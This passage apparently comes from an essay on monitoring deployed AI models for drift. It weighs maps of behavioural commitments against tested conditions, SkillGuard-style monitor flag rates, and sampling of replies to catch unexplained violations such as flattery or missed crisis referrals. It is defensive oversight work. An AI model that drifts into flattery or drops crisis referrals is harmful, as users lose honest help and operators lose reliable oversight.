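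If the operator lists every condition that might matter, at least one will nearly always be broken, because real traffic differs from test traffic in many ways. A single condition can also support many commitments. If sixty out of a hundred commitments had been tested only in short conversations, the arrival of long ones would reopen all sixty, and the operator would still have to choose which to check first. The table of slices against commitments could help rank them.

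Despite these objections, an incomplete map can still narrow the search. Fan and colleagues defend SkillGuard on similar grounds, as a monitor that gives reliable warnings without trying to find every fault. In the trial on real skills, it flagged 55 percent of the out-of-date skills and 7 percent of the rest. If a map of commitments did equally well, and a drift put ten commitments out of a hundred at risk, it would flag about twelve, of which five or six would actually be at risk. An operator who picked twelve at random would find about one.

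The figures in this argument come from software, where the assumptions are unusually easy to identify. A map for honesty and flattery might do much worse, and nobody appears to have tested one on drifting conversations. The argument also supports using the map only to decide what to check first. Four or five of the 88 unflagged commitments would still be at risk, and an operator who assumed that all 88 were safe would miss them.

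Operators can look for these gaps with a version of Ratiu and colleagues' indicator for unexpected losses. They would grade a small random sample of replies against the commitments whose conditions appear to hold, and investigate every violation that no broken condition explains. Some will be ordinary failures, occurring at the same rate as before. Others will reveal a condition missing from the table, such as the length of support conversations. For rare violations such as missed crisis referrals, operators would have to draw the sample from conversations that show signs of a crisis.
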